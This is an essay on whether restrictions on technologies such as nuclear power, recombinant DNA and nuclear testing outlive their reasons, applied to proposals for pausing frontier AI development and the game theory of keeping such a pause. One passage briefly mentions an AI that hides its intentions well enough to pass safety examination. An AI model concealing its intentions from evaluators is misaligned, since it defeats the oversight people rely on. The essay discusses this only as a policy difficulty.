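# Do restrictions on a technology end when the reason for them fades? Nuclear power, GM crops, recombinant DNA and the case of an AI slowdown

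## What it means for a restriction to outlive its reason

The restrictions that governments, and sometimes scientists, place on technologies they think dangerous have lasted for very different lengths of time. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), and the halt ended within about a year. Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and parliament did not pass a law preparing a return until September 2026, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law tells the government to write the rules for nuclear plants within twelve months, as Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains, but nobody yet has permission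 to build a reactor in Italy.

People now cite cases like these when arguing about artificial intelligence. Some researchers and campaigners want an AI slowdown, meaning any deliberate delay to the development of the most advanced systems, from a company's pause of a few weeks to an international prohibition. The head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, recently joined them, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). Whether a slowdown is wise depends partly on whether anyone could end it later if the danger turned out to be small.

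### The asymmetry argument

The usual case for taking the bet compares two mistakes. It runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how dangerous the most advanced AI will be, so any decision about its pace may turn out to be wrong.
2. If developers go fast and the danger was real, the result could be a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, up to and including human extinction.
3. If they slow down and the danger was small, the world loses some years of benefits, then lifts the slowdown and gets the benefits after all.
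4. A mistake that people can correct is better than one they cannot, so while the uncertainty lasts they should slow down.

The reasoning is older than the AI debate. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) borrows the idea of an option from finance, where people pay for a right they may use or let lapse because it keeps a choice open. It argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the debate about pausing AI, reports a rougher version of the same thought from supporters of regulation. They say that regulation fails in a predictable direction, usually stopping the bad things and good things along with them, which is reassuring as long as the good things can come later.

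Sunstein warned that applying the principle can be difficult because sometimes every choice risks irreversible harm, including the choice to regulate. The buyer of a financial option pays to keep two choices open. A slowdown that nobody can lift is not an option in that sense, because it rules out resuming development later.

A great deal therefore depends on the claim that people can undo a slowdown, which has three parts. First, somebody has to find out that the danger is small, or find a remedy for it. Second, the people with the power to lift the restriction have to lift it. Third, the benefits must still be available, without a new hazard created by the delay. The hazard that comes up most often is an overhang, unused potential in hardware or algorithms that builds up during a pause and that developers can exploit all at once when it ends. The history of other technologies is little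 help with overhangs, but it is much more help with the second part, since it contains many cases in which experts came to think a danger was small and the authorities then did or did not remove the rule.

Suppose the danger has gone and the restriction has the same probability of ending each year, called here the annual chance of lifting. The average wait in years is then one divided by that probability. At 50 percent the restriction lasts another two years on average, at 5 percent another twenty, and at 1 percent another hundred. The basic form of the asymmetry argument rests on the unstated assumption that this chance is high.

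How bad a long delay would be depends on whose interests count. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay that opposes long pauses, cites a calculation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made two decades earlier. He used a utilitarian standard that gives full weight to everyone who might ever live. Under that standard, a delay of more than ten million years could be worth accepting if it cut existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some equally permanent ruin) by one percentage point. A restriction that outlasted its reason by fifty years would then matter little, and only a permanent one would be a disaster.

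The calculation gives a very different result for people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and asks what would maximize the remaining life expectancy of the present population. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it arrives safely and its medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. The only options are to launch at once or never. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

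That threshold depends mostly on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would put the threshold at one in three. The comparison with never launching is still relevant, because a slowdown that nobody can lift means never launching. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, and lets safety research reduce the risk in the meantime, moderate delays become worthwhile. These are typically a single-digit number of years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. So a person could, with the same values, reasonably want a five-year pause and dread a fifty-year one.

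### Restrictions and how they unwind

A technology is usually held back by a restriction regime, meaning the laws, funding rules, licensing practices and voluntary agreements that together stand in its way. None of these has to be a ban. In 2014, for example, the United States government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, but did not make them illegal. This was a moratorium, which is a halt announced as temporary, with or without an end date, however long it actually lasts.

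Under a de facto ban, an activity is legal, but approvals are so slow, costly or uncertain that almost nobody attempts it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts American nuclear power as an example, since companies may lawfully build new plants, yet the country's nuclear capacity has been essentially flat since 1990. People disagree about how much of that is due to regulators. De facto bans are hard to end because there is no single rule to repeal.

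A restriction has a faded rationale when the danger that justified it has turned out to be small, has been solved, or no longer applies. A ratchet is a tendency for restrictions to be easier to tighten than to loosen, though loosening remains possible.

A restriction unwinds when it ends or weakens, which can happen in five ways. Legislators can repeal it, as the United States repealed its national prohibition of alcohol in 1933. A regulator can relax it in stages, as the US National Institutes of Health did with its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA. Lawmakers can keep the old rule but exempt a new class of products. Italy's law comes close to this, since the government is aiming at small modular reactors and other new designs and has no plan to revive the large plants of the past. A restriction can also expire under a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.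 The US ban on assault weapons lapsed this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. Finally, authorities can choose not to enforce a restriction. Dutch law still prohibits the sale of cannabis, but for decades the authorities have let "coffee shops" sell it in small amounts.

These routes require different degrees of political support. Repeal needs a majority willing to say that the danger has passed, often publicly and over objections. An exemption requires much less, because nobody has to admit that the old rule was a mistake. Under a sunset clause, the restriction's defenders must find a majority to keep it. Non-enforcement needs no vote, but a later government can revive the law, so few companies would put billions into a factory that depended on the law staying unenforced. Non-enforcement may also be the only way some restrictions end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*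 says it is unclear whether countries will ever lift their bans on human cloning and on editing the inheritable genes of human embryos, unless the bans at some point become infeasible to enforce.

### Why a restriction lasts

A restriction may last because people still want it, so its age alone does not show that something has gone wrong. Hardly anyone thinks the 1963 treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere should end, because radioactive fallout is as harmful as it ever was.

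A restriction may also last because nobody attends to it. Repeal takes up legislative time, and the people who would gain from it are often scattered or unaware of what they are missing. An act of 1839 still makes it an offense to carry a plank along a London pavement, presumably because no minister has had a reason to spend parliamentary time on repealing it. Or a restriction may last because someone benefits from it. A company that has already paid to meet a licensing rule has good reason to want the rule kept, since it makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that something similar could happen with AI, as people who fear for their jobs or prefer the status quo could take over a pause that others began for safety.

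A rule has outlived its reason only when inattention or private benefit keeps it in place. If people still want the rule, it still has a reason, even if outsiders disagree with it. One rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether voters or legislators would adopt the rule today if it did not exist. By that test, Italy's 39 years should not all be treated alike. Voters rejected nuclear power a second time in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, so it is hard to attribute at least the first 24 years to inattention alone.

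The test can be hard to apply. People get used to a restriction, and some want it because it already exists. Private benefit is also hard to separate from public purpose. If a majority votes to keep AI paused to protect employment, the pause has a new reason, and someone who believes in democracy may see nothing wrong with that. It is still a problem for the asymmetry argument, which rests on the assumption that a needless slowdown would delay benefits by only a few years because people would end it once the danger had passed. If people leave the slowdown in place, whether through neglect or by choice, the benefits do not arrive.

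### Who decides that a reason has faded

The record is hard to judge because people often disagree about when a danger is over, and their disagreement is only partly about the danger. A rule defended on safety grounds may also protect consumers' choice over what they eat or a town's say over what gets built nearby, or it may express distrust of an industry that people think has misled them. Studies showing that a product is harmless don't resolve these other concerns. Someone in Italy could be convinced that modern reactors are safe and still oppose them because, as ABC News notes, the country has no permanent repository for the waste from its last nuclear program and energy analysts doubt that new plants would pay.

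Proposals for AI already contain the same mixture. A 2025 statement, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is not a finding about safety. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI responds to the worry about pausing for too long by proposing to say clearly in advance when development should resume, and it wants a consensus that is democratic as well as technical. Under either proposal, researchers could solve the safety problem completely and the restriction would stay in force until the public agreed to lift it. Supporters would call that legitimate,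 but someone who had accepted the slowdown purely as insurance against catastrophe might feel cheated.

Stating in advance the conditions for ending a restriction at least gives people something to hold a government to, and doubters ask for it. In the discussion under *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a 2026 post in favor of pausing soon, one commenter reported that the facilitator of an AI safety course opposed a pause partly because it was unclear when to lift or extend it.

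A restriction also changes the evidence about whether it is needed. If almost nobody builds the plant or runs the experiment, a record without accidents is weak evidence either way, because a small danger and an effective rule would both produce it. Opponents of the restriction will take that record as proof that the fear was exaggerated, and defenders will take it as proof that the rule works. The evidence that a rationale has faded is strongest where people continued the activity under supervision or in another country, and someone recorded what happened.

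People who use this history to predict how an AI slowdown would end disagree about its lesson. One view, argued in the essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, is that restrictions tend to last, because regulators can always add another requirement and a temporary halt is easy to extend. Another is that restrictions tend to erode, because money and rivalry between countries work against them from the start, so a slowdown is more likely to end too soon than too late. Bostrom holds that the outcome depends on the form of the restriction, since a pause by one company with a lead over its competitors expires once a competitor catches up, while a tightly enforced global prohibition would leave no place where development could continue.

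## The view that an AI slowdown would tend to become permanent

Matthew Barnett made the fullest case for this view in 2023, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He wrote it for a debate among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI. An open letter that spring had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Barnett had no settled opinion about a six-month pause, but he wanted to know what would happen if it did not end on time.

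He sorts past moratoriums into two classes. Some ended quickly, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, the 2014 halt to gain-of-function funding and a partial moratorium that the US Food and Drug Administration placed on genetic screening in 2013. Others became bans with no end date, such as the 1958 halt to nuclear testing, which led to the treaty of 1963, and the moratoriums in many countries on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes. A handful of chosen cases can show that both outcomes happen, but not how often. The nuclear example also fits the second class poorly, because the moratorium had collapsed before the treaty replaced it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed.

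Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. By an indefinite pause he meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation, and that have no fixed or predictable end, though they need not last forever. "Advanced AI" here means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking.

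This figure is the chance that a temporary pause begins and then becomes permanent, not the chance that a pause would become permanent once begun. If governments had a 50 percent chance of imposing any serious restriction, Barnett's range would imply that a restriction, once imposed, had a 20 to 100 percent chance of continuing indefinitely. When a commenter took him to mean that a short pause would very likely become indefinite, Barnett replied that he had only called this somewhat plausible.

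Barnett describes three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could write one into law from the start, out of the kind of fear people have of human cloning. They could announce a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that it was in effect banned. Workers afraid for their jobs might want to keep a pause that others had begun, and so might groups that agreed with them about nothing else. Barnett mentions environmentalists afraid of uncontrolled growth and conservatives afraid for traditional values.

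Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because if companies had to prove their systems safe before resuming, none could. Many people worry most about an AI that hides its intentions, and one that hid them well enough would look the same under examination as one that had nothing to hide. Without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, he doubts that companies could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

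This argument depends heavily on the word "prove". People fly in aircraft and take medicines that nobody has proved safe in the strict sense, because regulators settled on a standard of evidence that manufacturers can meet. The argument would not apply to a pause with an achievable lifting condition (a stated test that must be met before it ends). But somebody would have to choose the condition. One commenter expected society to lift a pause carefully once safety research had advanced, and Barnett asked how anyone would know that it had advanced enough. At any date a large share of people will say it has not, since people disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how much danger is tolerable. Whoever ends the pause will therefore do so against many people's wishes. This difficulty arises even before the politics of repeal, because nobody could establish that the reason for the pause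 had faded.

### How an overhang could make a pause harder to end

Barnett also expects extensions because of the overhang. Suppose a pause forbids companies to train larger models. Manufacturers would still improve their chips and researchers would still find more efficient algorithms, since neither activity needs a giant training run. If the pause ended after a year, a company could train a model well beyond its last one. After five years it could jump much further, almost overnight, and society would have no experience of the models in between. Officials can foresee this, so if they hesitated to lift the pause in its first year, they would have more reason to hesitate in the second. Each extension looks cautious at the time but makes the eventual jump larger.

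If a restriction has a constant 20 percent chance of being lifted each year, it has only about a one in nine chance of still being in force after ten years. If the chance instead starts at 20 percent and halves every year, because lifting looks more frightening the longer it is delayed, the restriction has about a 65 percent chance of never ending. The halving is an invented figure, and if the chance fell slowly enough, every restriction would still end eventually. How fast it really fell would depend on whether fear of the jump grew faster than confidence in the safety research that the pause was meant to allow.

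The argument also assumes that the restrictions would be lifted all at once. A government could instead raise the permitted size of models in steps and watch what happened after each one, which would use up the overhang gradually. Barnett thinks a very slow unpausing would have a similar effect to an indefinite moratorium. That seems too pessimistic, since a release staged over five years would deliver some of the benefits at every stage. Bostrom raises a worse possibility, that the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, by which time no government can control them.

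### Putting off the launch

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He gives no probability for this, but he describes how procrastination could produce it without anyone deciding on a permanent ban.

One source of procrastination is hyperbolic discounting, the habit of discounting the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is a person who has resolved to swim but balks at entering the cold water. Explaining this with a constant discount rate would require a rate of around 50 percent per minute, which would be absurd in any other setting. The same habit could delay an AI launch. For example, a launch might cause 10 units of dread on the day and bring 12 units of benefit a year later, and the people in charge might count anything that is not happening today at half its value. A year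 ahead, they weigh 5 units of dread against 6 of benefit and schedule the launch. When the day comes, the dread counts in full, so they weigh 10 against 6 and postpone for a year, because the launch looks worthwhile again at that distance.

Procrastination can also arise when everybody is consistent. In Bostrom's analysis, people who are old or ill should generally want an early launch, since they may not live to see a late one, while the young and healthy have time to wait. Suppose the people with influence over the decision are never very old or very sick. A healthy 50-year-old in charge would rather wait twenty years. Twenty years later that person has retired, and their successor, another healthy 50-year-old, would also rather wait twenty years. If this keeps repeating, the launch never happens, even though each person's choice is reasonable.

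Bostrom thinks competition would probably keep a slowdown from becoming permanent, because a developer who keeps delaying will eventually lose to one who does not. He worries more about cases where a single actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing.

### Why governments keep policies they no longer need

The idea that temporary measures tend to stay is much older than the debate about AI. In *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew during the twentieth century through a series of emergencies, and never shrank all the way back. His publisher, the Independent Institute, sums up the pattern as "two steps forward, one step back". For example, a government with 100 controls over business might add 60 during a war and remove 45 afterwards, leaving 115 when the next emergency begins. Econlib's *Government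 Growth* mentions New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, as one of the emergency measures that remained.

Higgs's history gives less support to the idea of a permanent AI pause than the word "ratchet" suggests. After the Second World War, the government quickly dismantled much of the machinery it had used to control the economy. It kept an effective income tax and several new laws, and Americans became more willing to accept a large role for government. *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* argues that such institutional and ideological legacies matter more than the fiscal ones. It quotes the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who denied that we can "just drop the experiment whenever we choose". If AI followed this pattern, governments would lift the ban but keep the licensing office, the reporting rules and the belief that they may halt a technology.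 A second pause would then be easier to impose, because governments would have a precedent to copy. President Franklin Roosevelt modeled the National War Labor Board of 1942 on one from the First World War.

Even the fiscal ratchet is hard to confirm. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American figures going back to 1800 and could clearly identify only two ratchets, from the First World War and the Great Depression. Two other apparent ratchets, from the Civil War and the Second World War, were no longer clear once he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's budget to resemble the last. Higgs would reply that spending is the wrong thing to measure, and he may well be right. But his own claim is harder to check, because power and ideology are harder to measure than spending.

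Higgs also argues that a crisis produces a ratchet only if people already find the new powers acceptable. During the depression of 1893 to 1896, President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief to the unemployed because he thought the Constitution left such matters to local governments and charity, and government remained limited. Bostrom makes a related point about AI, that a pause is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence.

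None of this explains why voters would keep a restriction that hurt most of them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that this can happen even if every voter is rational and has no particular dislike of risk. In the paper's example, scaled up to 100 voters, a reform would give 60 people $200 each and cost the other 40 people $200 each. Forty of the winners already know that they will win. The other 60 voters know only that 20 of them will win and 40 will lose. Each of them has a one-in-three chance of gaining $200 and a two-in-three chance of losing it, an expected loss of about $67, so they vote no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have passed by 60 to 40 if everyone had known how they would fare.

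Their main example was trade. Businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed opening their economies, but became the policy's strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it. A vote on lifting an AI pause could look similar. Investors in AI companies would expect to gain, but a translator or an accountant could not know whether better AI would make them richer or replace them.

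Voters in the model can also make the opposite mistake and adopt a reform that most of them come to regret, but they then find out how they fare and can reverse it. Voters who reject a reform learn nothing new, so they reject it again the next time. Similarly, people would not discover during a pause who would have gained from continued development.

However, the bias Fernandez and Rodrik found protects the status quo, which at present is AI development. Before a pause exists, the same uncertainty should make people reluctant to impose one. Ciccone's *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on their article, emphasizes what people do after a reform passes. They move into the activities it favors and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome from the start. That would help entrench a pause, but also a decision to lift one.

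In *Policy Persistence* (a 1995 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999), Coate and Morris built a theory on this kind of adaptation. They proposed that firms spend money adapting to a policy, and that this spending gives them a new reason to defend it. They were dissatisfied with the usual explanation that interest groups defend the policies that benefit them. Farmers strong enough to keep a subsidy were presumably strong enough to obtain it in the first place, so their strength cannot explain why introducing a policy makes it more likely to be in place later.

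Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year in its current business. A new policy would let it earn $15 million in a different business, but switching costs $3 million each time. Before it switches, the firm values the policy at $2 million, the $5 million of extra profit minus the switching cost. After it has switched, losing the policy would mean spending another $3 million to move back and earning $10 million again, which leaves $7 million instead of $15 million. The policy is now worth $8 million to the firm. The increase is always twice the switching cost. If lobbying the government successfully costs $5 million, the firm would not have paid to get the policy introduced but will pay to keep it.

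Under an AI pause, the firms that adapted might include sellers of older models that face no stronger rivals, compliance consultants, and businesses that had trained staff for work AI could otherwise have done. Workers would also adapt by spending years on a qualification. In the model, the effect disappears if switching is free and grows with the cost of switching, so a six-month halt should create few defenders and a ten-year halt many more.

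Coate and Morris acknowledge that their result depends on the assumption that only the firm lobbies, because the policy costs each citizen too little to be worth organizing against. This assumption fits AI badly, since the companies that had bought chips and built data centers before a pause would be rich, organized and eager to end it, at least in the early years.

Coate and Morris also found that a leader who expects a policy to outlast its usefulness may refuse to introduce it, even when a temporary version would leave everyone better off. A believable promise to end the policy on time would solve the problem, but today's leader cannot bind the next one. For the same reason, people who accept the permanence view could block a short pause that they would otherwise have wanted.

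The officials who decide whether to lift a restriction have their own reasons to wait, even if nobody lobbies them. An official who approves an AI system that then causes a disaster will face an inquiry and probably lose their job, but one who rejects a harmless and useful system will seldom hear about it, because nobody can identify the people it would have helped. Suppose the chance of disaster is one in a thousand and the benefits would justify ten times that risk. Approval is then a good bet for the public, but the official would be risking their job for no reward. Refusal remains the safer choice for the official however small the risk becomes.

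People harmed by delay sometimes put pressure on regulators. In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS campaigned against the slow approval of drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration created faster routes to approval. But those patients knew which drugs they wanted and that they might die waiting. Someone with a disease that a future AI might have cured has no particular drug to demand, so the pressure on an AI regulator could be much weaker.

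### Would a lasting pause need a police state?

Barnett himself makes an argument that seems to undercut the claim that a pause would persist by default. He thinks that maintaining one for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich, and governments cannot even stop one another from acting as tax havens, which is much less lucrative. Enforcement would also get harder over time. By Barnett's figures, the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress could cancel the effect. (One commenter replied that few people would buy hardware at ten times the price, and that progress would slow without the profits.) Researchers can also improve algorithms in small groups and share what they find,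 so stopping them would mean policing what most people regard as free speech.

A restriction that persists by default should survive without much effort, which is hard to say of one that needs constant worldwide surveillance. Comparing the dates removes part of this conflict. Barnett's estimate covers any open-ended restriction that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, whereas the police state becomes necessary only after a few decades. A pause could last twenty years through inertia and moderate enforcement and then collapse. That is already far longer than the delays Bostrom's models usually recommend for people alive now. In reply to a commenter, Barnett also granted that a taboo might hold for many decades without a world government, though he thought this improbable because AI is easy to copy, promises enormous profits and does not disgust people as cloning does.

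The two claims also concern different governments. Inertia affects only governments that have adopted a pause and, with it, acquired cautious officials and groups with an interest in keeping it. A country could therefore keep its restriction for decades while the technology advanced abroad. This might be the worst result for people who wanted the pause for safety, because the careful countries would give up both the benefits of AI and any influence over how others built it.

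Bostrom's caveat about competition may reconcile these views more fully. A pause probably ends if rivals are free to go ahead, because whoever delays falls behind. If one authority decides who may build advanced AI, no rival forces a decision, so officials have time to hesitate and firms have time to adapt. The permanence view is most plausible as a claim about what would happen once somebody had established tight control. If governments had a 20 percent chance of ever doing that, and a pause under such control had an 80 percent chance of continuing indefinitely, the chance of both would be 16 percent, toward the low end of Barnett's range.

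One of Barnett's critics in the comments thinks tight control is far less likely, because people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Another commenter thought that a pause that lasted two hundred years would probably have relied on strong norms and on monitoring the specialized hardware used to build advanced AI, without constant surveillance of everyone. But this commenter would be very surprised if such a pause were possible. If it is, the main limit Barnett places on a pause's length would disappear, because governments could keep one going for a very long time without a police state.

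## The view that a slowdown can be lifted and is likelier to end too soon

Many people who want an AI slowdown worry that it would be hard to start and sustain, and think it would be easy to end. *Pause For Thought* reports that most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary, since no government could enforce one once people could train advanced AI on a laptop. One participant, David Manheim, who wanted an international treaty, came to accept that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe governments would keep a policy after everyone had agreed it was irrelevant. He is probably right about that, but the hard cases are those where only some people think the policy is irrelevant.

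Even the best-known advocates of a ban do not expect it to last forever. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*. Two years later he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say it cannot, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or some rogue group would get around the ban. They also think a permanent ban would be a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

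### Why letting go looks easier than holding on

A slowdown works only if everyone capable of building advanced AI holds back for as long as it lasts. Suppose ten governments and companies have that capability, and each has a 2 percent chance of abandoning the slowdown in any given year. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18 percent. The chance that all ten hold back for twenty years is less than 2 percent, compared with about 45 percent if there were two parties. These figures are invented, and a shared fear would make the parties' decisions less independent than the calculation assumes, but restraint would still be harder to maintain with more parties.

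A new government can also drop its predecessor's policy without showing that the danger has passed, as has already happened with some AI rules. Companies and states that expect to gain enormously from AI would press for this. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that progress in countries outside a pause would limit how long the pause could last. As those countries caught up, political pressure to lift the pause would grow, and governments would find it hard to lift it gradually. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was more sympathetic to pausing, described a similar fear in an email printed in *Pause For Thought*. The United States might notice that China was catching up and end its pause early, and companies would then exploit the overhang that the pause was supposed to keep them from using.

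*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* makes the case with game theory. Rivals can cooperate for a long time if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because a cheat gains once and then loses in every later round. For example, restraint might be worth 10 a year to a country, while cheating might bring an extra 30 at once but only 4 a year after rivals retaliate. The country would then lose 6 a year, wiping out its gain in five years. A race to superintelligence could be different, because the winner might leave its rivals permanently unable to retaliate.

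This reasoning assumes there is a prize for winning. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its makers, a government that understood this would have little reason to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory, and finds that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under certain conditions. A slowdown might therefore be fairly stable while governments were frightened and become unstable as they relaxed. This would fit the asymmetry argument well if governments relaxed only when the danger had gone, but they might also relax because nothing had gone wrong for a few years, or decide to take the risk because a rival seemed to be pulling ahead.

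### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers once tried a voluntary halt of this kind. By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had alarmed people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and invited the others to join. The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a treaty would open in Geneva, and to renew the suspension annually if the talks went well. Both superpowers hurried to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November before all three countries stopped.

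The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had paused nuclear testing without a signed agreement or inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the American commitment expire, saying that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country would not resume unless the West did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Even so, the other three countries held back for another year and a half.

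At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It tested a bomb on September 1 and more than fifty others by early November, including the largest ever exploded. It could not have prepared so many tests in a few days, so it must have been preparing during the talks. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers conducted more tests in 1962 than in any other year. President John F. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

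In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests out because they could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory, and without inspections an underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads debris that other countries can detect without inspections. The treaty has no end date, and any member may leave on three months' notice, but it is still in force. France and China never signed it. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

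People who expect an AI slowdown to collapse can point to the first three years of this history. The moratorium lasted about 34 months, and one government ended it for reasons unrelated to whether fallout had become less harmful. The burst of tests that followed also resembles an overhang, since weapons designers had accumulated ideas they could not try out.

From 1960, the United States kept to its promise not to test nuclear weapons even though the promise had expired, which is some evidence that restrictions last. The test ban treaty has lasted more than sixty years, but it is weak evidence that restrictions outlive their reasons, because the reason for it has not faded. It was also easier to keep than a full ban, because the nuclear powers could go on developing weapons by testing underground, and did. An AI agreement that left developers a similar way to continue might last just as long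 without slowing them much.

### How long rivals could keep a bargain

Inspections might have saved the moratorium, at least for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rival countries would keep supporting a verified AI pause. Each can detect cheating if it spends enough on monitoring, but detection helps only if there is still time to respond. In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so catching up would take less time the later the cheating began, and less than six months by month 24.

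As that window shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries, and the agreement is no longer self-sustaining. In the example this happens after 18.9 months, or after 25.5 months if both countries also commit to verified safety research. If monitoring instead costs half as much as in the basic case, it happens after 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worth making.

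Gan wanted to test proposals such as Plan A, in which the forecasters at the AI Futures Project imagine the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last 60 months, nearly twice the longest of these figures. The figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that computing power keeps growing. They would be longer if the pause also froze chip production, and PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* calls for halting relevant hardware improvements too.

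Algorithms would keep improving even if hardware were frozen. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. After ten years at that rate, a developer would need about one sixty-thousandth as much. For this reason, the paper proposes restricting research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. Even under a global agreement, leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence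 themselves.

Whether one defection would end a slowdown depends partly on what the other countries are prepared to do. The treaty proposed in Yudkowsky and Soares's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have no end date. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but on paper, leaving would not free it from the restriction. It would have to give up or destroy its large clusters of AI chips, and if it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its facilities.

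The draft also contains an easier way to loosen the rules. A simple majority on a council of 15 countries could change the limits on training, and two thirds could authorize exceptions, for instance for medical technology. Only a change to the treaty's basic purposes would need every member's agreement. But it is hard to imagine anyone forcing the United States or China to surrender its chips. The draft's notes mention the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which was also supposed to last indefinitely. The United States withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

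If a slowdown does collapse this way, its collapse isn't evidence that AI has become safe. Supporters of the asymmetry argument need a slowdown that ends once the danger has passed. One that ends whenever a rival cheats or an election goes the other way may end too soon or too late. Suppose researchers need ten years to make AI safe, and a slowdown has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, whatever they find. It has only about a 35 percent chance of lasting the ten years. If it does last, it will on average continue for another ten after the danger has gone.

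An early end might not cancel the benefits of a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) mentions the AI Futures Project's warning that an overhang could make progress very fast once an agreement ended. But in the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of a period of rapid progress adds about 0.03 to accumulated risk while developers wait and removes about 0.20 afterward. Later pauses do worse, and one that begins after about month 13 raises accumulated risk overall. The benefit of an early pause could disappear if doubling the speed of progress more than doubled the danger, because developers would speed up after the pause to catch up.

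### Long restraint through ordinary institutions

The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied technologies that people held back from developing despite strong reasons to do so. In 2023 he disagreed with Barnett and others, who had suggested that a long halt to AI would require a global police state. He asked readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear plant begun from then on would open in the United States until 2023. The listener might have predicted a war or an economic collapse, but ordinary regulation was enough, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

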